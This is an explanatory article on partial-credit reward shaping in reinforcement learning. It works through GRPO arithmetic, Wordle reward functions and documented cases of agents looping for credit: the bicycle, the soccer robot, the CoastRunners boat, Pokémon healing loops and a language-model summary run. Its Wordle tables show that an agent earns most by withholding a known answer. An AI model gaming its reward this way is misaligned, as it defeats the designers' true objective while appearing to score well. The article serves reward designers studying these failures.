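# Partial-credit rewards in reinforcement learning, and why agents trained on them repeat safe actions

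## What is partial credit, and why do designers use it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, without being shown the correct action. The program tries something, receives a score, and adjusts so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board and video games or control robots and, in recent years, large language models that write code or work through mathematical problems.

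Partial credit rewards partly correct work, much as a teacher gives marks for a sound method that ends in a wrong answer. Designers often use it for hard tasks, because an untrained agent often succeeds so rarely that a reward only for complete success gives it almost nothing to learn from. Partial credit can get learning started, but it can also teach the agent to repeat an action that already earns some credit instead of trying one that might finish the task.

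### Agents, rewards and returns

The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is the world it acts on. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025), the announcement of a public collection of environments, describes an environment as the world, the rules and the "feedback loop of state, action and reward". The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the position on a chessboard. An *action* is anything the agent may do in that state, such as moving a bishop. The *reward* is a number that the environment, or code the designer has written, assigns to the result.

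The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters. If the agent is a language model, the model is the policy and its actions are pieces of text. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task. Because the policy works with probabilities, two rollouts from the same starting point can go quite differently, and learning depends on that variation.

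The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 1, timing makes no difference. Training code for language models often gives a whole rollout a single number at its end, and then reward and return are the same thing. What the algorithm tries to raise is the expected return, the average over all the rollouts that the policy might produce. An average can be high because of rare large rewards or because of frequent small ones, and the algorithm has no preference between the two.

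The *true objective* is what the designer wants, such as a won game or a program that runs. A *sparse reward* is given only for complete success, so it follows the true objective closely. *Partial credit* is a reward for an action or result that is partly correct, such as code that passes a third of its tests or a robot hand that has moved closer to a cup. It is a form of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to the true objective to guide learning. The term comes from animal training.

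### How a policy learns from a group of rollouts

Policy-gradient methods are a widely used family of learning algorithms. In outline, the current policy generates a batch of rollouts, and the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with a baseline, which is roughly the reward the policy could have expected. The algorithm then shifts the network's parameters slightly, making the actions in a rollout more probable if its reward was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. A larger gap produces a larger shift. The changed policy then generates a new batch.

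The procedure assigns credit crudely. In the basic version, it reinforces a clever opening move and a foolish third move equally if both occur in the same winning game. Such errors average out only over many rollouts, as the foolish move also turns up in lost games.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that engineers often use on language models, takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm measures each attempt against the others. *From Responses To Trajectories*, a set of slides on training agents this way, reduces the method to three steps: group the rewards, compute advantages, update the policy. For a group of n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the *group-relative advantage* of rollout i is

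Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

If one rollout in a group of four succeeds and earns 1 while the other three earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then makes the successful rollout's actions more likely and the others' actions less likely.

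Adding the same amount to every reward in the group does not change the advantages, because the mean rises by that amount too. Multiplying every difference by the same factor does not change them either, because the standard deviation scales with it. A group with rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 therefore produces the same advantages as the group above, 1.73 for the best rollout and −0.58 for the rest. With partial credit, this means that a lead of 0.1 can push the policy as hard as an outright win. Some implementations do not divide by the standard deviation, and in those the smaller lead pushes the policy one tenth as hard. Prime Intellect's *Reference*, the documentation of a training library, describes the quantity simply as "Advantage over group mean".

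If all the rewards in a group are equal, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group takes as much computing time as any other but gives the policy nothing to learn from.

### Why a sparse reward stalls

Suppose a rollout succeeds with probability 0.001, and the algorithm samples rollouts in groups of eight. The chance that all eight fail is 0.999⁸, or about 0.992. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, every rollout in a failed group gets the same reward, so the group provides no learning signal. On average, the algorithm must sample about 125 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, to get one that does.

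The position improves quickly as the policy gets better:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% |

But a policy at the top of the table has little chance to improve, because it learns only from groups that contain a success. Larger groups do not help much. With 64 rollouts in a group, the share of groups that contain a success rises to about 6%, but each group takes eight times as many rollouts, so the number of rollouts per success does not change. Designers can start the agent on easier versions of the task, train it on solved examples first, or change the reward so that failures no longer all receive the same reward.

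Partial credit is most needed for weak policies and hard tasks. As the table shows, a policy that already succeeds one time in ten gets a usable signal from most of its groups under the sparse reward.

### Wordle as a learning task

In the word puzzle Wordle, the player has six tries to guess a secret five-letter word. After each guess, the game colours each letter green if it is in the right position, yellow if it occurs elsewhere in the word, and grey if it does not occur. In an example from *Playing Wordle*, a programming handout from Willamette University, the hidden word is RELIC and the first guess is RATES. The R turns green, the E turns yellow, and the other three letters turn grey.

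Repeated letters need an extra rule. According to Jane Street's *Eldrow* (2022), the game marks the green letters first, then works from left to right and marks a letter yellow only if the answer has an unmatched copy of it left. If the answer is STEAK, the game marks only the first E in EERIE yellow, because STEAK has only one E.

Wordle is convenient for experiments with language models. *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a guide from the machine-learning company Hugging Face, notes that the game is purely textual, that it requires reasoning about feedback, and that each guess takes only eight tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Models with about a billion parameters, which is small by present standards, can get better at it.

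The game is also hard enough to show the problem with sparse rewards. Suppose it picks the secret word from a list of 2,300. An agent that guessed six different words from that list at random would win about one game in 380, and about 98% of groups of eight games would contain no win.

### The Verifiers reward

Verifiers, Prime Intellect's open-source library for building training environments, includes a Wordle environment whose reward code is public. The game itself comes from TextArena, a collection of text games for language models. The code combines four terms into one number per rollout:

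R = C + C/n + L + 0.2F

C is 1 if the agent found the word and 0 otherwise. C/n is a bonus for speed, where n is the number of guesses, so a win on the second guess adds 1/2 and a win on the sixth adds 1/6. L is the partial credit, which applies only to unsolved games. It adds 0.2 for each green letter and 0.1 for each yellow letter in the latest scored guess. F is 1 if the agent wrote its guesses in the required format. The code sets a weight only for the format term. The other three terms get the library's default weight, which is 1.0 according to Verifiers' description of its scoring class.

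In the page's example, the answer is STEAK and the agent guesses CRANE, then STEAL, then STEAK. By the page's own formula, this earns 1 + 0.33 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.53, although the page prints a total of 2.53. If the agent had run out of guesses with STEAL as the latest scored guess, it would have earned 0.8 for the four green letters and 0.2 for format, for a total of 1.0.

No unsolved game can earn more than 0.8 in letter credit. Four greens give 0.8, and the fifth letter cannot be yellow because the only position left is the one it already occupies. Three greens and two yellows, as when the agent guesses TRAIL and the answer is TRIAL, also give 0.8. A win on the sixth guess earns about 1.17 before the format term. Every win therefore earns more than every loss, as it should, but how much more is up to the designers. The same page includes a suggested alternative set of weights, with 5 for a correct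 answer, 2 for letter credit and 0.5 for speed. Under those weights, the loss with STEAL earns 1.8 in total and a win on the sixth guess earns 5.28, compared with 1.0 and 1.37 under the default weights.

To find the "latest scored guess", the function that computes L searches backwards through the game's messages for one with exactly three lines, the layout of ordinary feedback, and counts the green and yellow marks in it. It does not add up credit over the six guesses or look for the best one. If the game answers a malformed guess with a message of some other length, the function skips that message and credits the previous guess. Something similar may happen at the end of a lost game. Verifiers' *TextArenaEnv* describes how the library returns the closing message without the usual reformatting, so the letter credit may well come from the fifth guess instead of the sixth. This is an inference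 from the code, and a designer who relied on this reward would want to test it.

None of the four terms compares a guess with earlier guesses. If the agent repeats STEAL, it keeps its 0.8 whether the game accepts the word or rejects it with a message in another layout. Repeating a word lowers the reward only indirectly, because the wasted turn reduces the speed bonus of a later win or uses up a chance to win.

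### The OpenEnv reward

Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Wordle with GRPO using TRL* trains a language model on the same TextArena game with a much simpler reward. (OpenEnv is a framework for running environments, and TRL is Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning on language models.) The tutorial defines no scoring terms of its own. After each guess, the code overwrites the stored reward with the one the environment returns, or with 0 if the feedback includes an invalid-move notice. The trainer reads the stored value at the end of the game.

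According to Hugging Face's guide, the environment returns 1.0 for a win and 0.0 otherwise, which makes this a sparse reward. Hugging Face's *TextArena Environment* also mentions separate signals for green and yellow letters. Hugging Face's server code attaches these signals to each observation as additional information but doesn't add them to the reward. A designer who wanted to give partial credit could add them.

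The two rewards compare as follows for a game whose answer is STEAK, assuming a correct format throughout:

| Outcome | Verifiers | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Win on guess 1 | 2.20 | 1 |
| Win on guess 3 | 1.53 | 1 |
| Win on guess 6 | 1.37 | 1 |
| Loss, latest scored guess STEAL | 1.00 | 0 |
| Loss, latest scored guess CRANE | 0.40 | 0 |
| Loss, no letter in common | 0.20 | 0 |

The tutorial's prompt tells the model it cannot reuse a word. The tutorial's code, like Verifiers', doesn't check for this and leaves any enforcement to the game. The omission matters less here because a wrong word earns 0 whether it is new or repeated.

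Hugging Face chose the simple reward deliberately. Its guide reports that in the company's experiments with Wordle and Sudoku, binary rewards gave "cleaner training signals than shaped rewards with partial credit". The guide offers this as a practical tip, without accompanying measurements. It adds that GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so their ranking matters more than their absolute scores. That is true, but it does not show that binary rewards are better, because partial credit also changes the ranking by separating failures that a binary reward leaves tied. Whether this helps depends on how good the new ranking is and how often the model wins without partial credit. In the guide's own Wordle runs, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to repeat itself less and make more correct guesses but could not win consistently, while a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, could.

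### Telling failures apart

Consider four lost games with the answer STEAK, in which the latest scored guesses are BREAK, SHORT, CRANE and LIGHT. Under the sparse reward all four earn 0, and the group is worthless for training. Letter credit gives BREAK 0.6 for its three greens, SHORT 0.3 for a green and a yellow, CRANE 0.2 for two yellows and LIGHT 0.1 for one. The format term adds the same 0.2 to each and so drops out. The mean letter credit is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.187, which gives these advantages:

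| Latest scored guess | Letter credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| BREAK | 0.6 | 1.60 |
| SHORT | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| CRANE | 0.2 | −0.53 |
| LIGHT | 0.1 | −1.07 |

The algorithm can now adjust the policy toward higher-scoring games, even though the agent hasn't won any. This helps to the extent that the kind of play that ends near the answer also wins more often. There is some reason to expect this in Wordle. *Reward and Exploration Strategies for Solving Wordle with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents in training frequently guessed words that the feedback had already ruled out. An agent that plays this way discards green letters it has found, which lowers its reward under letter credit. A sparse reward gives it 0, the same as an agent that used every clue and missed by one letter. When a policy wins only one game in a thousand, it has to learn almost entirely from differences like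 this between lost games.

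## When does repeating a safe action pay better than finishing the task?

Letter credit lets a learning algorithm rank lost games, but it also rewards the agent whether or not it wins. A *repeated safe action* is one known to earn some credit or avoid a penalty, which the agent chooses again instead of one that might finish the task. The agent may repeat itself because it has not learned enough, or because repeating earns more than finishing. A designer can check for the second case by arithmetic before training.

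### The break-even condition

Suppose an action earns c and leaves the agent where it was, free to take the same action again. If nothing ever ends the rollout, the return from repeating it is

V = c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Suppose an agent repeats a safe action forever and earns a reward of c at each step. The rewards after the first form the same series multiplied by γ, so the discounted return V satisfies V = c + γV, and V = c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, V is 10, ten times a single reward of 1 for finishing the task.

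The agent could also collect credit for a while and finish later. Suppose it can finish at any moment for a reward B, which ends the rollout. Waiting one step earns c and shrinks the final reward from B to γB, so waiting pays if

c > (1 − γ)B

This condition is equivalent to c/(1 − γ) > B. After waiting one step, the agent faces the same choice, so it waits again and never finishes. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, any credit above 0.01 per step is enough to cause this.

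So far we have assumed that the agent can reach the goal in one step with certainty. If the goal is k steps further away and the agent earns nothing on the way, finishing is worth only γᵏB. If the attempt also succeeds only with probability p, and failure ends the rollout with no reward, it is worth pγᵏB on average. Repeating the safe action therefore becomes more attractive as the goal gets further away or success becomes less likely.

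Most training rollouts have a step limit. Without discounting, an action that earns c on each of T steps earns cT in total, so a reward of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 over 100 steps. If finishing the task earns 1, an agent that could time its finish perfectly would earn 10.9 by repeating the action for 99 steps and finishing on the last.

### Two Wordle calculations

These calculations are illustrations, not measurements. They use the default Verifiers weights and leave out the format term, which is the same on both sides. They also assume the game scores the final guess and a repeated word keeps its credit.

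Suppose the answer is STARE and the agent's fifth guess was STERN. The S, T and R are green and the E is yellow, which makes 0.7 in letter credit. The Verifiers reward credits only the latest scored guess, so repeating STERN on the sixth guess keeps the 0.7. A new word earns about 1.17 if it wins. If it loses, say it earns 0.4, as STOCK would. With a probability p of winning, the new word is worth

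1.17p + 0.4(1 − p)

This exceeds 0.7 only if p is above about 0.39. An agent whose new words win one time in five earns more on average by repeating STERN.

The result depends heavily on the score of 0.4, which a careful player would never get. The feedback on STERN fixes the positions of four letters, since the E can only go at the end, and leaves STARE and STORE as the likely answers. STORE is wrong but still has four greens and earns 0.8. A word that fits all the feedback keeps every green and reuses every yellow letter, so it cannot earn less than an earlier guess. When only the last guess counts, repeating a guess is therefore better only for an agent that often ignores feedback. The earlier experiments with Wordle agents found that agents in training often ignore it.

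Now suppose the designer adds letter credit for every guess that does not win. The agent opens with STERN and has five guesses left. Repeating STERN five times earns 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. A certain win on guess three earns 0.7 for guess two and 1.33 for the win, or about 2.03, because winning ends the income. The table counts everything from guess two onward, with STERN repeated until the win:

| Outcome | Letter credit | Win and speed bonus | Total |
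|---|---|---|---|
| Win on guess 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Win on guess 3 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 2.03 |
| Win on guess 4 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 2.65 |
| Win on guess 5 | 2.10 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
| Win on guess 6 | 2.80 | 1.17 | 3.97 |
| No win | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 |

The quickest win earns the least. Winning on guess two instead of guess three adds 0.17 to the speed bonus but loses 0.7 in letter credit. An agent earns the highest return by knowing the answer and withholding it until the sixth guess. Greater skill doesn't fix this, because an agent that knows the answer can also choose a wrong word closer to it. For example, four repeats of STORE followed by the answer, STARE, earn 4.37.

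### When failure costs more than doing nothing

The safe action may be to do nothing at all. Suppose an attempt earns B if it succeeds and costs d if it fails, while inaction earns 0. The attempt is worth making only if pB exceeds (1 − p)d, which means

p > d/(B + d)

If the reward is 1 for success and -1 for failure, attempting the task is better than doing nothing only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. The untrained agent in the previous section succeeds one time in a thousand, so a penalty of only 0.01 per failure is enough to make inaction the better policy. The agent then stops making the attempts it might have learned from.

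In a competition on controlling a simulated human skeleton, the original reward deducted very little for not moving, and one team's agents learned to stand still (*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, 2019). The team multiplied the deduction by eight and capped it at 12, so that standing still earned slightly less than zero while walking at the correct speed still earned 10. Similarly, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), combining credit for staying near the lane centre with safety rewards can produce a driving agent that persistently follows other vehicles at low speed. The survey calls this a local optimum, so it may not be the best policy even under that reward.

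### The bicycle and the soccer robot

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known early case, in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At each step the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that a penalty for falling was enough to teach balance. Across 40 agents, each agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

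Riding to the goal went less well at first. Klassen (2016) quotes the bicycle paper's explanation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The reward gave credit for riding toward the goal but deducted nothing for riding away, so the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned credit on the part of each circle that approached the goal and rode the rest without a penalty.

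Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at one end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. Each round trip therefore gains 1, so without discounting or a time limit, repeating it eventually earns more than any finite goal reward. With γ = 0.99, the break-even condition implies that an agent next to the goal should finish, because stepping back and then forward earns 0.98 but reduces the discounted value of the goal reward by 1.99. Raising the bonus from 3 to 5 makes the detour worthwhile again.

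Later accounts have changed the bicycle story. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes infinite reward from riding in small circles. In Parr's version, from another set of lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the agent gets extra credit for balancing and circles because turning toward the goal is risky. That reward could also cause circling, but the original explanation was that the agent wasn't penalized for riding away from the goal.

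In another such case, designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it again and again. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits the example to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Parr adds that the robot never tried to score. Each touch earned credit and left the ball within reach for the next one, while scoring required the robot to give up the ball. A potential-based reward equals the change in a score assigned to each state, and Ng and colleagues trace well-known faults in reward shaping to rewards that don't have this form.

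The later paper *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) reports similar behaviour in a simulated soccer striker whose team was losing. The striker received small rewards for dribbling from a distance and for moving to the ball, and it ended up standing on the ball. It scored 1.7 goals on average, compared with 74 for a second agent that had to reach a minimum level of reward. The second agent also earned more reward, so standing on the ball was not the best policy. An observer could not tell from behaviour alone whether a player had a faulty reward or had stopped learning too early.

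### The boat race

The boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) scored higher by looping than it could have by finishing the race. OpenAI trained it on CoastRunners, a video game in which the player races a boat around a course. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race.

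The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. OpenAI reports that this earned a higher score than completing the course in the normal way could, and that the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The break-even condition depends on the comparison with completing the course, though the comparison with humans is better known. The reappearing targets provide the steady reward c, which the boat gives up if it moves on.

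DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that made going in circles the optimal policy. That description is reasonable, although OpenAI's researchers used the game's existing score rather than adding the points as a training aid. The game's makers had designed that score for people, most of whom would try to finish the race anyway.

### Pokémon Red

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed view by retraining their agent with parts of the reward removed. The agent plays roughly the first fifth of a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player explores a map, catches creatures and uses them in battles. Progress includes beating Brock (the first major opponent), crossing a cave called Mt. Moon and reaching Cerulean City. The agent starts with 10,240 steps and gains another 2,048 for each event it completes, such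 as an important battle or part of the story.

The reward has four parts. The agent earns 2 for each completed event and 0.005 for each map position it visits for the first time. The third part rises with the total level of the agent's Pokémon, but more slowly once that total reaches 22. The fourth part, for healing, is 2.5 times the fraction of health the agent restores to each Pokémon, summed over the party. Losing health doesn't reduce the reward, so an agent can earn the healing credit repeatedly by getting hurt and recovering, much as the bicycle agent could earn credit by riding away and coming back.

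The agents that started with Bulbasaur collected healing rewards on a large scale. In Mt. Moon they fought wild Zubats, which drain health from their opponents, while Bulbasaur used a move that drains health back. These battles were nearly endless and gave frequent healing rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a healing centre for another reward. Some runs with other starting Pokémon found a different loop, fighting near the starting town and returning to the player's mother to heal.

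| Agent | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle (baseline) | 99% | 85% | 12.8 |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 99% | 91% | 1.5 |
| Charmander | 69% | 53% | 25.9 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 94% | 88% | 2.7 |
| Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 399.3 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 8.7 |
| Squirtle, no exploration reward | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
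| Squirtle, exploration reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0.0 |

Pleines and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, and results varied widely between runs, so small differences mean little, but the Bulbasaur result is not small. Removing the healing reward also hurt play in some ways. The Squirtle agent beat Misty, the second major opponent, in 27% of episodes with the reward and 7% without it. Agents without the reward also stopped using the healing centres, which serve as places to restart after a defeat. Removing the level reward, by contrast, raised the average number of milestones from 4.19 to 4.60.

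The break-even condition helps to explain the exploration results. The agents used γ = 0.997, so delaying an event worth 2 by one step reduces its value by 0.003 × 2 = 0.006. The normal exploration reward adds at most 0.005 for a step onto new ground, slightly too little to make up for the delay. When that reward is multiplied by ten, it adds up to 0.05, and the agent gains more by exploring than by completing the event as long as there is new ground nearby. Agents trained with the larger reward explored almost exclusively and avoided even battles and menus. But without any exploration reward, the agent visited only 35 positions on average and reached no milestones.

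By the same calculation, restoring one Pokémon from no health to full health every 400 steps earns enough to justify postponing an event. The Bulbasaur loop could therefore plausibly earn more than progressing through the game, though this doesn't prove it. Completing one event makes others possible and extends the time available, so progress is worth more than a single reward of 2. Pleines and colleagues report milestones and behaviour, but not the total rewards of looping and progressing agents, which would show which policy earns more.

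In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) also found loops in the opening minutes of the same game, with agents pacing between two tiles to collect small movement rewards. They counted a loop whenever an agent visited one position more than ten times or often repeated a pattern of button presses, and 41.2% of 1,000 episodes met that test. Their published reward includes 0.2 per unit of distance moved, with a discount factor γ of 0.999. If every one-tile step earned 0.2 and looping carried no penalty, endless pacing would earn a discounted total of 200, four times the largest single reward in the game. They added penalties for repeated positions and button patterns, and the share of episodes with loops fell to 4.7%.

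### Larger final rewards, step costs and discounting

An obvious remedy is to raise the reward for finishing, B, until (1 − γ)B exceeds c, the reward for one more safe action. Soccer robots now often have rewards of this kind. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a goal a weight of 1,000, against 0.05 for speed toward the ball and 0.1 for forward speed. If we assume that a robot runs at one metre per second and γ is 0.99, delaying a goal by one step loses 10 in discounted reward and gains at most 0.15.

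In Wordle with credit for the last guess only, a larger reward for winning also reduces the advantage of repeating a safe guess. With the alternative Verifiers weights, which reward a win more heavily, repeating STERN earns 1.4, a new word that loses earns 0.8, and a win on guess six earns 5.08. Trying a new word therefore has the higher expected reward if it wins more than 14% of the time, down from 39%.

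But if every guess earns credit and there is no discounting, no final reward is large enough to stop the agent from delaying. Adding 100 to the reward for every win makes winning far better than losing, but the sixth guess is still the best time to win. In the formula, (1 − γ)B is zero when γ = 1, however large B is. A larger win reward also has no effect in a group of rollouts with no wins. Parr notes that carefully balancing the scale of each reward might work but is tricky in practice.

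With a penalty of d per step, each repetition earns c − d, so a penalty at least as large as the credit removes any gain from repeating. In the Wordle case with credit for every guess, a penalty of about 0.67 per guess would make it best for an agent repeating STERN to win as early as possible. A smaller penalty may only reduce the gain. With c = 0.1, d = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, an endless loop is still worth 5.

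Step penalties create a new risk that the agent will learn to end rollouts early by failing, where failure ends them. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that earns nothing else and never finishes has a return of −10. If falling over ends the rollout for a penalty of 5, falling over immediately is the better policy. Large penalties can also disrupt learning. Mudireddy and Patibandla's first penalties for loops and button-mashing made training collapse, so they made the penalties about ten times smaller.

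The reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) combines several of these measures. A soccer robot earns 10 for a goal and loses a little at every step. It earns credit for getting closer to the ball and normally loses credit for getting farther away, which prevents the exploit that the bicycle agent used. It doesn't lose this credit when the ball is moving toward the goal, since it would otherwise be penalized for a successful kick.

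Lowering the discount factor makes an endless loop less valuable, but it shrinks the reward for a distant goal as well. For a loop that earns 0.1 per step, the final reward has to exceed these amounts:

| γ | Value of the loop | Final reward needed, goal available now | Final reward needed, goal 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 12.2 |
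| 0.999 | 100 | 100 | 102 |

For a goal 20 steps away, lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95 makes reaching the goal more competitive with repeating a safe action, but lowering it further to 0.9 makes it less competitive. The best value for a goal k steps away is k/(k + 1), which maximises γᵏ(1 − γ). Even at that value, a final reward of 1 for a goal 20 steps away beats only loops that earn less than 0.018 per step, so no choice of γ makes it beat a loop that earns 0.1 per step.

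Heavy discounting can lead an agent to favor a slightly earlier reward over a much later one. When Pleines and colleagues let their Pokémon agent choose its starting Pokémon, it consistently chose Charmander, although Squirtle is the better choice against Brock. Charmander was one or two button presses closer, so the reward for choosing came slightly sooner. Beating Brock took more than 3,000 steps on average, and at γ = 0.997 a reward 3,000 steps away is discounted to about 0.01% of its value.

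Agents may keep looping even after a designer corrects the rewards. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), researchers trained agents to cross a small grid using a shaping reward based on distance. In 3 of 10 runs the agents never learned, and almost every training rollout ran to its limit of 324 steps. Rollouts that timed out in those runs collected 2.51 to 2.77 in total reward, while reaching the goal earned only 2.11 to 2.14. The researchers then changed the shaping so that timing out earned less than reaching the goal, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned, compared with none under the sparse reward. The trained agents looped about as often as before. Ten runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the higher reward for timing out evidently was not the only cause, and the paper does not establish what else contributed.

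## Why do agents get stuck repeating when a better policy exists?

Training can settle on repetition even when finishing the task would earn more reward. A policy-gradient method compares only the actions the current policy takes, so a better policy has no effect on training until the agent happens to try it.

In the Wordle position from the previous section, the answer is STARE and repeating STERN on the sixth guess earns 0.7. A careful player chooses between STARE, worth about 1.17, and STORE, worth 0.8, and so earns 0.98 on average. An agent that ignores most of the feedback might win with only one new word in twenty and average 0.35 on the rest, which makes its new words worth 0.39 on average. To reach careful play, this agent has to keep trying new words while it is still bad at choosing them, even though repeating STERN earns more during that time.

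### How repeats crowd out new guesses

To keep the example small, treat the sixth guess as the whole task and suppose the policy attempts it four times. Two attempts repeat STERN and two try new words that lose. The mean reward is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.179, which gives these group-relative advantages:

| Sixth guess | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| STERN again | 0.7 | 0.98 |
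| STERN again | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| New word, wrong | 0.4 | −0.70 |
| New word, wrong | 0.3 | −1.26 |

The algorithm makes repeating STERN more likely and both new words less likely. The better new word earned 0.4 and would have had an advantage of +1 in a group containing only the two new words. Here the repeats raise the group average above 0.4, which makes that word's advantage negative, so the agent loses a comparison that might have taught it to choose new words well.

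A win would change the result. If the word that earned 0.3 had been STARE, it would have had an advantage of 1.55, and the two repeats would have had −0.15 each. But when new words win one time in twenty, only about one in ten groups with two new words contains a win. The other nine reinforce the repeats, and the next batch of rollouts contains fewer new words. The table shows how this changes groups of eight as repetition spreads, if new words keep winning one time in twenty:

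| Chance that a rollout repeats | Groups with at least one win | Groups in which all eight repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 7.7% | 17% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 43% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 92% |

In the last row of the table, a win occurs about once in 250 groups. The policy mostly produces groups of equal rewards, such as 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, in which every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Four rewards of 0 or four of 1.17 would give the same result. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that 1.17 was available, so the policy stays where it is.

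Trying a new word occasionally may not be enough to stop the agent repeating. In a group with seven repeats and one new word, the new word gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, if it earns more than the repeats' 0.7, and −2.65 if it earns less. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how much more or less it earns, so a reward of 100 would give the same 2.65. Such groups therefore favour new words on average only if more than half of those words beat the repeat. The break-even point based on average rewards was lower, at 39%.

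Without the division by the standard deviation, the average push toward repetition is

q(1 − q)(0.7 − V)

where q is the chance that the policy repeats and V is the average reward of its new words. With V = 0.39 the push is positive. If the agent somehow learned to choose good words and V rose to 0.98, the push would reverse, but q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the policy repeats half the time and only about 0.01 when it repeats 99% of the time. The nearly fixed policy would change course about 25 times more slowly.

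### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training runs on language models also deduct a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a, and π₀(a) is the probability under the starting model. If the starting model repeats STERN 20% of the time and the trained policy does so 99% of the time, the divergence is 1.54.

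When every advantage is zero, the penalty still has a gradient, and the updates begin to move the policy back toward the starting model. New words then reappear. Most of them still lose, so the groups contain differences again and the advantages push the policy back toward repeating. If the agent gets no better at choosing words, and the algorithm uses plain reward differences, the two forces balance when

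q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × exp((0.7 − V)/β)

where q₀ is the starting model's chance of repeating. With q₀ = 0.2 and V = 0.39, the policy settles at 85% repeats when β is 0.1 and at 99.8% when β is 0.04. A much larger β of 1 keeps repeats down to 25%, but a penalty that strong would also hold back most useful learning. The penalty helps only as far as the starting model behaves better than the trained one, and a starting model that already repeats itself gives it nothing better to return to.

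In Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a small language model reached an all-equal group almost at once. Mukherjee trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts, with eight attempts per post and β = 0.001. The reward was

−|20 − number of characters|

and took no account of what the summary said. The model began to fill its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. All eight attempts came out 256 characters long, every advantage became zero, and the model stopped improving. This happened within the first hundredth of a pass through the data.

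This run is better described as a policy stuck far below the best available reward than as reward hacking, the post's term for it. Under Mukherjee's reward, a summary of 20 characters earns 0, while one of 256 characters earns −236. The random numbers may once have been an improvement. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so prose that runs to the token limit earns around −1,000, whereas digits that take one token each earn −236. Strings of digits would then have scored above the group average whenever the other attempts were long prose, much as STERN does among worse guesses. This explanation is inferred from the reward and the token limit.

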